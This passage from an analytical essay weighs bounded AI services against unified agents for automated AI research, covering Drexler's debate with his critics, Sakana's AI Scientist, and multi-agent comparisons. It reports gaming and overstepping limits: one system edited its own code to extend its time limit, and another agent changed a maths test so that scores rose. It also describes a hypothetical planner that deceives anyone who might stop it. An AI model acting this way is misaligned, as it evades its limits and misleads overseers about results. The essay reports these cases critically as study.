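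A strategy that people choose slowly can also allow a fast response. The United States has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, yet the strategy provides for immediate retaliation. In the same way, a research director could approve a programme, its budget and the conditions under which agents may change course, then leave the agents to work. Drexler expects senior decision-makers to keep this authority, because the risks of giving it up would grow while the benefits shrank. In the coding sessions that Anthropic studied, people similarly made most of the planning decisions but few of the execution decisions.

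The argument that choosing research programmes adds little delay weakens as research gets faster. If a programme takes 90 days and choosing it takes one, the choice is about 1 per cent of the total time. If automation shortens the programme to nine days, the choice is 10 per cent. To keep the delay small, the director has to approve larger programmes less often and leave more decisions within each one to the agents. The argument is strongest for projects that stay slow however fast research becomes, such as building a data centre.

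Choosing from a list of options also gives people little control if the list is manipulative. An adviser rewarded for results would in effect maximise

$$P(a)\,V(a)$$

where $P(a)$ is the probability that the client accepts proposal $a$ and $V(a)$ is its expected value if carried out. Suppose project A is worth 10 and has a 50 per cent chance of acceptance, while project B is worth 8 and has a 90 per cent chance. The adviser proposes B, since 7.2 is more than 5, and any wording that makes clients more likely to accept improves its score. Drexler's remedy is to score advice on $V(a)$ alone, that is, on the result to expect if the client follows it. The adviser then proposes A and gains nothing by persuasion.

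But Drexler also warns that competition may favour advisers whose messages are appealing but harmful, because their developers succeed by attracting demand. A laboratory that makes the final decisions could therefore still lose much of its influence over them.

### Research that does not divide cleanly

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2019) expects services to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman AGI. He doubts that services would stay competitive after that. He thinks powerful services are hard to make safe individually, and weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

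One reason to merge services is that many complex tasks do not split into separate parts. Ngo gives the example of writing his own essay about Drexler's ideas. He had formed an overall impression of them through reading and conversation, and he kept revising it as he wrote. He cannot see how one service would understand the ideas and another write about them. Research has the same problem when a scientist chooses an experiment because several earlier results looked slightly odd. A written handoff could list the results but leave out what made them seem odd together.

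Ngo objects to requiring that people specify, or at least understand, what each module does and how it connects to the others, not to modules themselves. Learned structures were outperforming human-designed ones even on the relatively simple tasks of 2019. He adds that if any useful computation counted as a service, each lobe of the human brain would be one, and calling it that would not make the whole brain any safer.

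He also points out that people use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks. If the services need similar faculties, combining them in one system is probably more efficient. If that system can also pick up new tasks quickly, developers don't have to retrain it, and it begins to resemble the AGI that Drexler considers unnecessary.

Ngo's most direct challenge to automated AI R&D concerns the service that coordinates the others. To combine them for unfamiliar tasks, it needs a broad understanding of the world, and it would probably also need training on episodes of arbitrary length to carry out and monitor complex plans. It could then become a long-horizon agent that uses the other services to reach its goals. Ngo guesses that Drexler would divide the coordinator into bounded services too. If so, they disagree about how well the divided version would compete.

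Drexler argues that a unified agent looks simpler only because its mechanisms are hidden. It still needs some way to divide up work, pass on information and combine the results, and putting these functions inside one system does not explain how they work. In correspondence that Shah published with his permission, Drexler adds that any mechanism that can integrate an agent should also be able to integrate services. Services could exchange learned numerical representations instead of written memos, and developers could jointly train services that often work together.

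This is a good answer to the claim that separate services must lose information, but Shah replied that services become more opaque as they are more closely integrated. A researcher can read a memo to see what information the next service has, but can't learn this by reading a list of several thousand numbers. The services might then match a unified agent's performance by giving up some of the transparency that made them attractive.

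### One objective or many

Shah bases his main objection on the record of deep learning. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained end to end replaced systems assembled from hand-designed parts, and in 2019 he saw the same happening in robotics. He agrees that services will probably come first, because structured systems need less computation, but he expects a single agent to do better at most tasks once developers can build one.

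Drexler describes general ability as many tasks, each with its own relation between input and result. He asks what data, architecture and objective would efficiently train one system for conversation, driving and AI research at once. Specialised parts can also transfer knowledge to one another that a single task would seldom teach. A driving system may almost never encounter a child chasing a ball into the road, but a separate model of human behaviour could have learned about such chases from playgrounds. He told Shah that direct links between distant fields, such as organic synthesis and ancient Greek, are probably sparse.

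These examples support specialisation across the whole economy better than within a research project. Designing an experiment and analysing it have much more in common than chemistry and Greek, and both contribute to the same result. The earlier example, in which an architecture and a learning rate had to be chosen together, is typical of the dependencies that optimising for a single objective can account for.

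End-to-end training on whole projects takes a lot of computing, though. If one attempt at a coding task uses 0.1 hours of computing and one attempt at a research project uses 100 hours, then 10,000 attempts take 1,000 hours for coding and a million hours for research. A laboratory would naturally train the separate stages first, as both men would expect.

Shah later argued, more carefully, that for a task of difficulty $d$, an integrated system outperforms a structured one on the kinds of cases it was trained on once resources (data, computation and model size) exceed some level $R^*(d)$, which increases with $d$. As resources grow, integrated systems take over one task after another, while people use structured systems for new, harder tasks. He concedes that structured systems are likely to cope better with unfamiliar cases, which matters considerably for research because it consists largely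 of such cases.

Developers can also merge only some of the services, for example by training the designing and analysing services together on a shared objective while leaving the reviewing service separate. Whether the result was a set of services or an agent would then depend on which connections they trained, and competition might favour merging some stages but not all of them.

### A planner joined to an executor

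In the discussion of Shah's summary, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked why someone wouldn't assemble an AGI from services, or use services to design one, as soon as they could. Drexler had written that AGI agents, unlike services, would require conceptual breakthroughs. Dai suspected it might be enough to connect a service that makes plans to one that carries them out and give the pair internet access.

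In Shah's example of why this might be safer than it sounds, a planner thinks for an hour and returns a plan, and an executor performs only the next step. Both are bounded services. But Dai pointed out that a bounded planner asked to cure cancer could still return a plan that harmed people and deceived anyone who might stop it. Someone in a hurry could also remove the features that made plans readable to people. Shah admitted that he had put the point wrongly, and now placed the danger in the contents of the plan rather than in the planner's own goals. He thought the contents would be easier to inspect. He also agreed that Drexler's arguments were not strong enough to convince everyone.

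In AI research, the assembly of services could be a simple loop. A planner reads the record of past experiments and proposes the next one, then an executor runs it and adds the result to the record. If each cycle takes an hour, 720 cycles make a thirty-day project. Each service call has a time limit, but the project has no limit unless somebody sets a deadline or budget.

Shah thought Drexler would not call this an AGI agent, because nobody had trained the whole system towards a long-term goal. That difference is real, and a person can still read the plan between steps. But a company that wants results may not care whether it has an agent or a loop of services. Dai's objection therefore weakens Drexler's claim that a general agent would be hard to build more than it weakens his claim that services would be just as useful, because the loop itself consists of services.

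### After large language models

Drexler reassessed his report in 2023, after the release of GPT-4. He thought its abstract model of AI development still fitted well, although large language models were very different from anything he had anticipated. He had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, but one general model could translate, write code and answer medical questions.

Drexler concluded that general abilities make specialisation easier, because developers can fit one model to many roles through further training or instructions in its prompt. But he accepted that language models had "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut his argument that a unified agent must be more complex, since they showed how one system could have many abilities. He wrote that general agents might be easier to develop than he had thought, and that their development seemed likely despite the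 value of services. He still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unitary agents were more valuable or safer. The reassessment skipped the section on strategic decisions, including his view of competition there.

The economics of sharing a model explain much of what changed. Suppose a laboratory needs $n$ services, that abilities they all use, such as reading and reasoning, cost $F$ to train, and that fitting a model to service $i$ costs another $c_i$. Training the services separately costs $nF + \sum c_i$, and starting from one shared model costs $F + \sum c_i$. The saving is

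$$(n-1)F$$

If sixty services share one model, the laboratory pays for their general abilities once instead of sixty times. Ngo was right that shared faculties favour a common system in the sense of a common model. But the laboratory gets the full saving even if it gives each copy of the model one bounded task and then shuts it down, so the saving is no reason to let one agent run the project.

A shared model weakens some of the controls in Drexler's 2019 report. Drexler noted there that a component cannot perform a task that requires information it lacks. A general model brings broad knowledge to every task, so developers have to rely more on limits to its tools, time, budget and access to project data. Independent review is also less useful if the author and the reviewer are copies of one model with the same blind spots. Drexler answered in 2023 that developers can make models differ through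 training and prompting, and that communication and lasting memory remain optional, though how much such copies differ in practice has to be tested.

Sharing a model also makes Dai's scenario easier to bring about. Barak's picture of a predictive model with a light adapter implies that turning a service into an agent may take only wider instructions, a memory and permission to continue. A company can therefore try a more unified design without abandoning its services.

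Drexler has continued to argue for arrangements of many AI systems. He proposed "open agencies", which combine human guidance with AI systems that plan and implement, as an alternative to opaque, unitary agents. A June 2025 article on his site *AI Prospects* claims that "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role". In January 2026, Clark wrote in *Import AI 441* that Drexler recasts AI as an ecology and considers the institutions needed to direct it. A general orchestrator fits this later view if its role is limited and is one among others.

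### What later systems could show

Drexler and his critics Ngo and Shah all expect capable services to arrive before a superhuman unified agent, so a successful research system built from separate stages is weak evidence for Drexler's view. Comparing such a system with a unified agent on the same task as models improve would be more informative. If Shah is right, the system with separate stages should lead at first and then fall behind. A fair comparison would give both designs equal resources and count the coordination overhead.

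| What to observe | If bounded services stay competitive | If integrated agents overtake them |
|---|---|---|
| The same research task over several generations of models | The best systems keep stages that people can test separately | Merged systems overtake structured ones, beginning with easier tasks |
| The coordinator | Its work splits into bounded jobs without much loss | It performs better with longer runs and wider authority |
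| Agents assembled from services | They are easy to build but have little advantage | They appear quickly and take work from separate services |
| Research direction | People choose among options and keep pace with rivals | Laboratories that remove people from the choice move ahead |

The terms of the test need to be fixed in advance because Drexler counts coordinating other services as a service. If a coordinator could run indefinitely, choose its own projects and still count as a service, no result could count against his view. The deadline, budget and assigned question therefore have to distinguish bounded services from unified agents.

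Research direction will be the hardest of these to judge. Ngo predicts that once a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice, there will be no reason to keep one. Drexler expects the people in charge to stay. A director who approves every recommendation would technically satisfy Drexler's prediction but would only add delay. A laboratory could test whether its directors improve decisions by recording how often they reject the first option they are offered, and whether the projects they choose instead turn out better.

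## The AI Scientist: from a fixed pipeline to open-ended search

Sakana AI, a start-up in Tokyo, released The AI Scientist, an automated AI researcher, in 2024 and has since rebuilt it twice. Every version takes a project from an idea to a finished paper, so comparing them shows which boundaries between stages the designers removed, kept or added as models improved. The company also has a competitive motive. According to The Decoder's *Sakana AI bets AI that improves itself can break the compute arms race*, it sees AI systems that improve their own design as a way around the race for ever more computing power, and The AI Scientist is on its roadmap to such systems.

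### The 2024 version

*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a pipeline that starts from a human-written template for each research topic. Each template contains a small working program, such as one that trains a little language model on Shakespeare's works in a few minutes, along with plotting code and an empty conference paper.

A language model then proposes changes to the template, building on an archive of earlier ideas. It writes an experimental plan for each idea and rates the idea for interest, novelty and feasibility. It also searches a database of scientific papers and discards ideas that are too similar to published work.

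Next, a coding assistant called Aider lists the experiments and edits the template to run them in order. If a run crashes or takes too long, Aider reads the error message and tries again, up to four times. After each experiment, it writes notes in a journal and revises the plan for the next one. It runs at most five experiments.

Aider also writes the paper, section by section, from its notes and plots. A reviewer built on OpenAI's GPT-4o then scores the paper using a major conference's guidelines. The score can go into the archive and influence later ideas, so this version could already carry knowledge from one project to the next.

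The 2024 version of The AI Scientist followed a fixed order of stages, but one assistant planned the experiments, ran them and wrote them up. In that respect it was more unified than its successor, which gave these jobs to different models.

Lu and colleagues put the cost at less than $15 a paper and estimated that the system could produce hundreds of medium-quality papers a week. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist*, point out that the system's most positive reviewers had not tried it and relied on Sakana's own information. According to Teletica's *Inteligencia artificial en la ciencia*, independent testers compared the results to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline. Some papers had unfinished sections, few or outdated references, and numbers that were wrong or invented. The testers still thought the system had potential, since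 a paper took 3.5 hours instead of the 20 or more that such a student would need, and cost between $6 and $15.

Those figures leave out the cost of finding the invented numbers. If a researcher who costs $60 an hour needs two hours to check a $15 paper, checking costs eight times as much as writing. Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) recall in *The Agentic Scientist* that the system also edited its code to extend its own time limit.

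### A tree of experiments

Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) write in *The AI Scientist-v2* that they redesigned the system because people had to write a new template for every topic and because running experiments in a single sequence made the research short-sighted.

The 2025 version needs no template. It consults the literature while forming a proposal that resembles a paper's abstract, then writes its own first program. Where possible, it uses standard data sets from the public repository Hugging Face.

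Its experiments form a tree. Each node is one attempt, with its plan, code, results, figures and any error message. If the code crashes, the system marks the node as buggy. If the code runs, a model that reads images checks the figures, and a missing legend or a misleading plot also makes the node buggy. The system then picks several nodes to extend in parallel. Each pick follows roughly this rule:

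$$
n_{\text{next}} = \begin{cases} \text{a buggy node} & \text{with probability } q \\ \arg\max_{n \in W} \hat{v}(n) & \text{with probability } 1-q \end{cases}
$$

Here $W$ is the set of working nodes, and $\hat{v}(n)$ is a language model's judgement of how promising node $n$ is, based on its measured performance, how its training progressed and the quality of its plots. The system tries to repair buggy nodes and improve working ones.

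A tree lets the system go back to an earlier experiment, unlike a single line. Suppose the second experiment in the optimiser project adds a faulty learning-rate schedule. In the 2024 version, each change built on the one before, so experiments three to five would inherit the fault unless Aider detected it. With a tree, the system can return to the first experiment and try something else.

The experiment progress manager divides this search into four stages. The preliminary investigation ends when a basic prototype runs. Tuning ends when training has stabilized and the code works on at least two data sets. The main experiments and ablation studies end when their computing budget runs out. If the main experiments finish much faster than expected, the manager suggests more complex ones. After each stage, a language model picks the best node as the root of the next stage's tree, and the manager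 repeats the best experiments to measure how much the results vary.

So the designers loosened the order of experiments within a stage but added stage boundaries that the 2024 version did not have. At each boundary, the system keeps only one line of work. If the baseline that performs best after tuning is not the one that benefits most from the new idea, the system may miss the better combination, as separate services did in the earlier example of an architecture and a learning rate.

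The larger stages also stayed separate. According to *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, the project's March 2026 paper in *Nature*, the experiments start from a structured file containing the hypothesis, set-up and measures of success, and the writing stage receives a language model's summary of the experiment journal. An ordinary program moves the project to the next stage when preset conditions are met, so the search can choose the next experiment but not the next stage.

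The published version also divides the work among several models, with Claude Sonnet 4 writing the code and o3 producing the ideas. The team used several models because small trials showed that each was better at some jobs than others, but it expects that future models may combine these abilities. A single model could then do all the work without any change to the stages.

### Three workshop papers

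Sakana's researchers tested the 2025 version by submitting three papers to a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops accept more preliminary work than the main conference, and this one accepted about 70 per cent of submissions, compared with the main conference's 32 per cent. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from AI, but not which ones.

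One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance. The researchers withdrew it, as they had agreed with the organisers beforehand. The other two scored too low, and the team thought none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

No person edited the papers, but the researchers chose three of the system's approximately forty ideas, ran each one several times, and submitted the best manuscript from each set of runs. If each run had a one-in-ten chance of producing an acceptable paper, ten independent runs would produce at least one with probability $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 0.65. Yamada and colleagues say they wanted to know whether the system could produce one acceptable paper, not how often it would.

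The successful paper used simple arithmetic expressions to test a way of helping neural networks handle new combinations of familiar parts, and found that it did not help. The reviewers liked the clear account of a negative result. The researchers later examined the code and found that about 57 per cent of the data overlapped between the training and test sets, a serious flaw in a study of how networks handle new cases. One caption also described a result incorrectly, and one of the paper's claims contradicted its own figure. The system had more freedom to search, but it still could not reliably judge its own experiments.

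Most later evidence about the system comes from an automated reviewer, which can score far more papers than people can. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* reports that this reviewer was about as accurate as human reviewers in predicting acceptance. The measure was balanced accuracy:

$$
\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{(1 - \text{FPR}) + (1 - \text{FNR})}{2}
$$

On papers from 2025, the automated reviewer accepted 52% of the papers that had been rejected (its false positive rate) and rejected 17% of those that had been accepted (its false negative rate). In an earlier study at a different conference, human reviewers had a false positive rate of 17% and a false negative rate of 52%. Balanced accuracy is about 66% in both cases, but the automated reviewer is much more lenient. Its scores are more useful for comparing versions of a system than for deciding whether a paper is good.

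*The Little Scientist* (2026) also objects that the reviewer in the 2024 and 2025 versions shares the biases of the model that produced the work, so a paper could score well because it makes mistakes that the reviewer would make too.

### The 2026 version adds contracts

Lange and colleagues published the latest version in October 2026. It puts a coding agent inside each step and makes the handoffs between steps stricter. Coding agents could do much longer tasks by then, so the designers could have given the whole project to one agent instead.

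One reason was that earlier versions checked only loosely whether the code matched the idea, which could lead to weak tests and overfitting. The other, they argue, is that agents that repeatedly edit a program to raise its score can end up merely tuning settings. Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* is an example of this lighter approach, with a coding agent that keeps editing and testing a training program within a fixed budget.

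In the new system, several workers investigate ideas in parallel, and each worker runs two agents in turn. An ideation agent reads the task, the history and the other workers' conclusions, but it may not run experiments or change code. It writes a contract containing a hypothesis that an experiment could disprove, an ordered plan, and a list of conditions the experiment must meet, called rubrics. The software rejects a contract with missing parts. An execution agent then writes and tests the code. A new program replaces the worker's best one only if it works correctly and scores higher.

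Other agents design ablation studies, write the paper and compare its claims with the data. At the end of each cycle, the workers share what they have learned. The system can periodically archive and clear this shared memory, because old notes may bias new ideas.

| | 2024 version | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A person's template for each topic | Code that the system writes itself | A program and tests, from a person or a drafting agent |
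| Order of experiments | One line of up to five | A tree within each of four stages | Parallel workers, each improving its own best program |
| Main handoffs | Plans, notes and plots | A structured idea and a summarised journal | A checked contract, then stored results |
| Checks | AI review of the finished paper | Image checks and AI review | Rubrics, an audit of claims and AI review |

As the table shows, every project again needs something like the template: a starting program and a way to score improvements. A drafting agent can produce both for simple tasks but may fail on larger ones, and the researchers prepared the five tasks in their main evaluation by hand.

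The stricter checks also missed an important failure. In one set of experiments, the system tried to improve the training of a model that solves mathematics problems. In two of three runs with the model Kimi K3, the agent also changed the test, for instance by taking the majority of several answers instead of a single one. If a model is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of three independent answers is right about 65 per cent of the time, even with no improvement in training. The task instructions called for better training but did not require the test to stay the same. Neither the rubrics nor the scoring program caught the change, and the researchers found it only when they checked the programs by hand.

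A development version also helped write a paper accepted as a talk at ALIFE 2026, an artificial life conference. People chose the project's direction and benchmarks, set the initial rubrics, applied the best method to a new kind of problem and checked every reference. Before submission they added text equal to 17.5 per cent of the manuscript and deleted 10.7 per cent. They also changed a claim that the new method "significantly exceeds" a standard one to say it performs "on par". The acceptance is therefore not evidence that the 2026 version does better unassisted research than the 2025 version.

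### Agent Laboratory and its human checkpoints

Agent Laboratory divides research among agents named after jobs in a university or company. Its three phases are literature review, experimentation and report writing (Schmidgall et al., 2025, *Agent Laboratory*). The PhD and Postdoc agents plan the experiments, two engineer agents prepare the code for the data, and the Professor and PhD agents write the report (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025, *AgentRxiv*). Software tools for experiments and writing improve the drafts using scores from a language model.

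The system can run without people or in a co-pilot mode, in which a person guides it at checkpoints. Schmidgall and Moor, citing the original experiments, say that co-pilot mode can improve the quality of the research. A person who corrects a plan in time can prevent wasted experiments, as with approval of the large training run in the earlier example. The benefit comes from the handoff where someone can intervene, which a single agent could also offer if it stopped to ask.

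*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts the cost of an Agent Laboratory paper at about $2.33 with GPT-4o. This figure and Sakana's $15 come from different experiments with an earlier generation of models, so they do not show which design is cheaper.

### How recent systems mix designs

Kong and colleagues, whose survey covers developments up to June 2026, sort end-to-end research systems into four classes: sequential pipelines, systems that search among alternatives or improve themselves, systems built from skills and tools, and systems in which many agents work together, sometimes on the scale of a research community.

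Actual systems mix these designs. Sakana's 2025 version is a pipeline with a tree search inside it, and its 2026 version combines a pipeline with parallel search, several agents and shared memory. FARS is a large-scale pipeline of specialised agents. It used 11.4 billion tokens, the units of text a model processes, or about 114 million for each of its 100 papers.

Kong and colleagues find that effective systems increasingly have separate layers for exploring ideas, testing them with tools and checking the results. ARIS, for example, ran more than twenty experiments overnight, removed claims that the evidence did not support, and revised a draft until its review score rose from 5.0 to 7.5. This trend toward layered designs conflicts with the idea that competition is already merging every stage into one agent. But designers may also be copying each other's layouts without testing whether a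 simpler one would work.

The survey also finds that systems produce work faster than they can verify it. Code can run without errors while implementing the wrong algorithm, and no fully autonomous system has consistently met the standards of major conferences. Kong and colleagues conclude that collaboration under human control is still the most reliable arrangement.

### Better models or looser structure

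Sakana's system has clearly improved since 2024, but its models changed along with its structure. For example, the 2025 version used reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 to write its papers, which did not exist when the 2024 version came out.

Let $Q(s, m)$ be the quality of research from structure $s$ with model $m$. The improvement from an old system to a new one is then

$$
Q(s_2, m_2) - Q(s_1, m_1) = \big[Q(s_2, m_2) - Q(s_1, m_2)\big] + \big[Q(s_1, m_2) - Q(s_1, m_1)\big]
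$$

The first bracket is the gain from the new structure, and the second is the gain from the new model. Separating them requires $Q(s_1, m_2)$, the quality of the old pipeline with the new model. The main results for the 2025 and 2026 versions do not include that comparison.

The evidence about models alone is better. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* kept the template-free structure and changed the main model, and the automated reviewer gave higher scores to papers from newer models. Lange and colleagues ran 70 projects with the 2026 version, covering five tasks and 14 combinations of model and harness. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of harness, and the harness that ranked lowest with GPT-5.6 Sol ranked highest with Claude Opus 5. However, all these projects kept Sakana's division of the work, so they tested different coding agents within one structure, not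 different structures.

The evidence for the tree search is harder to interpret. Papers from the template-free version scored higher when the system could explore more nodes, but more nodes also mean more attempts. If one experiment in five gives a useful result, the chance of getting at least one is about 67 per cent with five experiments and about 99 per cent with twenty, with or without a tree. A fair comparison would give a linear pipeline the same number of attempts.

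Lange and colleagues did vary parts of the structure while using the same model, again on the mathematics task. The best programs raised accuracy on unseen problems from 47.8 per cent to as much as 68.0 per cent, mainly by combining and tuning published techniques. Two workers matched a single worker's best score in less than half the time, but four brought no further benefit. Two workers that could not share notes progressed more slowly than two that could, although their final scores were not significantly different. With only three runs of each arrangement, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

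This is some evidence that shared memory speeds up research, which a company in a race would value. But every arrangement kept the ideation and execution agents apart, so the result does not support giving one agent authority over the whole project. Lange and colleagues suggest that reliable research depends on how agents are coordinated as well as on the underlying model. However, they did not compare their system with a single coding agent that could move freely between stages, or with a set of bounded services, using the same model, task and budget.

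## One agent compared with several at equal cost

A group of agents usually uses more computation than a single agent, so it may do better simply because it makes more attempts, as Sakana's tree search may have done. An experiment testing whether dividing the work helps must give the group and the single agent the same model, task and total computation.

### Three ways to improve a training program

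Shen, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research*, started from the training program in Karpathy's *autoresearch*. The score is validation bits per byte, which measures how badly the trained language model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. If $P_{t-1}$ is the current program, $\Delta P_t$ a proposed change and $L$ the score, the system keeps the change only if

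$$L(P_{t-1} + \Delta P_t) < L(P_{t-1})$$

The study compared three arrangements. In the first, a single agent proposes one change, trains the model, keeps or discards the change, and starts again. In the second, several subagents each propose and train a change at the same time, in separate copies of the code. If more than one change improves the score, a coordinator tries to combine them, and the system keeps the combination only if it scores higher than the best individual change.

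The third arrangement is a team of three experts, who specialise in architecture, the optimiser and its schedule, and efficiency and memory. They edit one shared copy of the code in a fixed order over six turns, reading the current code and each other's short explanations. Training starts only after the last turn, and an engineer agent tries to repair the program if it crashes. Shen and colleagues fixed the order because unrestricted conversation between agents can cause many more crashes.

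All three arrangements had the same safeguards: small edits in a strict format, a quick check for errors before training, and a common record of what had worked or failed. The subagents and experts used the model GLM-4.6V, and the coordinator and engineer used GLM-4.7. The experiments ran on an Nvidia RTX 3090, a much weaker chip than the H100 used for the original *autoresearch*.

Shen and colleagues tested time limits of 300 and 600 seconds, which must apply to each training run rather than the whole search, because 50 rounds of training could not fit into 300 seconds. With the 300-second limit, the subagents found seven improvements in 50 rounds and the team found three. The single agent made moderate progress at first and then stalled.

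They also recorded whether each proposal broke the format, failed the quick check, crashed during training or ran to the end. The subagents had the lowest rates of failed checks and crashes, while the single agent failed often. The team's errors, which included missing imports and arrays whose dimensions no longer matched, accumulated as its experts edited the same program, whereas a subagent's mistake affected only its own copy. If each of six edits to a shared program had a 95 per cent chance of leaving it in working order, the chance that all six would do so is $0.95^6$, or about 74 per cent.

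However, the team made more varied changes than the subagents. The subagents spent many rounds reducing one setting, the relative width of one type of layer, from 4 to 0.75. The team changed the attention pattern, the learning-rate schedule and the size of an embedding table in a single proposal. With the 600-second limit, it combined changes to layer widths, the encoding of word positions and the schedule.

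In the earlier example, changing either the architecture or the learning rate alone increased the error, but changing both reduced it. The coordinator combines only changes that have already helped separately, so it would never try this pair. A team that discusses the whole program before training could propose both changes together.

Shen and colleagues conclude that teams are better suited to deep redesigns when they have more computation. This is plausible because a team needs time to recover from broken proposals, and a complicated change may need longer training before it improves results. But the evidence comes mostly from what the team proposed, and the team did not find more improvements than the subagents did.

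The comparison also did not give each arrangement the same total computation. With three subagents, 50 rounds can take 150 training runs, not counting the combined versions, while the team needs about 50. If the subagents used all 150, their seven improvements amount to one per 21 runs, compared with one per 17 for the team's three. The subagents may therefore have done better because they searched faster, not because they used computation better. A laboratory with spare chips would still value the speed. Letting a single agent propose three changes at a time, and training all of them, would test whether the subagents were necessary.

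### Measuring overhead and errors

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger comparison outside AI research. The current version covers 260 configurations, which combine nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with five architectures and six benchmarks. The tasks are web browsing, financial analysis, planning in the game *Minecraft*, office work, software repair and command-line work. Software repair is close to the building stage of AI research, and some of the command-line tasks involve training models.

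One of the five architectures is a single agent. In the independent architecture, several agents work alone, and an aggregator joins their outputs without checking them against each other. In the centralised architecture, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results. In the decentralised architecture, the agents discuss the task in rounds until they reach a consensus. The hybrid has an orchestrator but also lets the other agents message each other directly. Kim and colleagues gave all five architectures the same prompts and tools, and matched their reasoning budgets at an average of 4,800 tokens per attempt.

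They define coordination overhead as

$$O = \frac{T_{\text{multi}} - T_{\text{single}}}{T_{\text{single}}} \times 100\%$$

where $T$ is the number of turns, each a round of reasoning and response. The single agent took 7.2 turns on average and the centralised group took 27.7, which is an overhead of 285 per cent. The overhead was 58 per cent for independent agents, 263 per cent for the decentralised group and 515 per cent for the hybrid. When the budget is fixed, extra turns leave less reasoning for each one. Spread evenly, 4,800 tokens would give the single agent about 667 tokens per turn and the hybrid about 108.

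The number of turns also grows faster than the number of agents $n$. Kim and colleagues fitted the curve

$$T = 2.72\,(n + 0.5)^{1.724}$$

which predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. These predictions extend a curve fitted to the averages of small groups. Groups of the same size also differed a lot: three independent agents took 11.4 turns, and three that debated took 26.1.

There are two measures of error amplification, and they give very different numbers. The first compares failure rates on whole tasks:

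$$A_{\text{task}} = \frac{1 - P_{\text{multi}}}{1 - P_{\text{single}}}$$

where $P$ is the share of tasks that succeed. The single agent succeeded 46.6 per cent of the time and the independent agents 37.0 per cent, so $A_{\text{task}}$ is $0.630/0.534$, or about 1.18. The independent agents therefore failed about 18 per cent more often.

The second measure uses each run's records to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many more answers were wrong. The estimate is 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for the decentralised group, 5.1 for the hybrid and 4.4 for the centralised group.

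The ranking suggests that having one agent check the others' work helps. For example, the centralised group left out necessary context in 8.3 per cent of cases, while the single agents did so in 15.8 to 25.2 per cent. More communication also created coordination failures, such as conflicting assignments, which occurred in 12.4 per cent of the hybrid's cases.

The single agent and the centralised group probably used different numbers of tokens, despite their matched budgets. Their success rates were almost the same, at 46.6 and 46.3 per cent, so equal token use would have given them almost the same success per token. But Kim and colleagues report that the single agent achieved about three times as much success per 1,000 tokens. The matched budget may have left out some of the tokens that the agents used to read and write messages. If so, the centralised group used about three times as many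 tokens for almost the same average result.

### Tasks that gained and tasks that lost

The averages hide large differences between benchmarks. The table gives the single agent's success rate and the best and worst results among the four groups, with the change relative to the single agent in brackets.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | Centralised, 63.1% (+81%) | Independent (+57%) |
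| Web browsing | 31.8% | Decentralised, 34.7% (+9%) | Independent (−35%) |
| Office work | 62.9% | Decentralised, 66.4% (+6%) | Independent (−11%) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | Independent, 35.0% (+2%) | Centralised, 27.8% (−19%) |
| Software repair | 52.2% | Hybrid, 51.1% (−2%) | Independent, 44.4% (−15%) |
| *Minecraft* planning | 56.8% | Hybrid, 34.6% (−39%) | Independent, 17.0% (−70%) |

In financial analysis, one agent could read the news about a merger while a second searched company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. An orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent had to do these tasks one at a time and often made little progress on any of them.

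In *Minecraft*, a single agent could make a wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting. The centralised group assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Only the third agent's work was necessary, because looking up the recipe was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory. Dividing the task was harder than doing it, and the group spent much of its budget on messages about it.

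For AI research, the software repair results are probably the most relevant, and they slightly favour a single agent. However, each configuration attempted only 20 of the software and command-line tasks, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

### What the fitted model can predict

Kim and colleagues also fitted a regression model to predict success from the capability of the AI model, the number of tools, the number of agents and several measures of coordination. The part that matters most here is

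$$\hat{P} = \dots + 0.040\,x + 0.250\,b - 0.236\,x\,b$$

where $x$ is the logarithm of one plus the number of agents and $b$ is the single agent's success rate on the task. Both are on a standardised scale, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The effect of adding agents is $0.040 - 0.236\,b$, which becomes negative when $b$ is above about 0.17. On the ordinary scale, that is a success rate of about 45 per cent. Several agents should therefore help on tasks that one agent usually fails and get in the way on tasks it already does fairly well.

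If this is right, better models will create pressure to merge services, because a single agent will pass the threshold on more tasks, much as Shah predicted. Comparisons would also go out of date quickly, and the strongest models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025.

The true threshold could be well above or below 45 per cent, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the coefficient 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Command-line tasks were also below the threshold on average, but the centralised group did worse on them than a single agent. When Kim and colleagues accounted for the correlation between results from the same benchmark, the interaction behind the threshold was no longer statistically significant.

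The detailed measures of coordination add little to the predictions. The full statistical model explains about 37 per cent of the variation in results it was not fitted to, while a version with only model capability, tools and number of agents explains 36 per cent.

The full model selected the best architecture for 87 per cent of held-out configurations, compared with 54 per cent for a model that used capability alone. But those configurations came from the six benchmarks used to fit the model, and its predictions of success rates were much less reliable on a new benchmark. A laboratory would therefore learn more by testing both arrangements on its own research tasks than by putting its numbers into the model.

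### The dispute of June 2025

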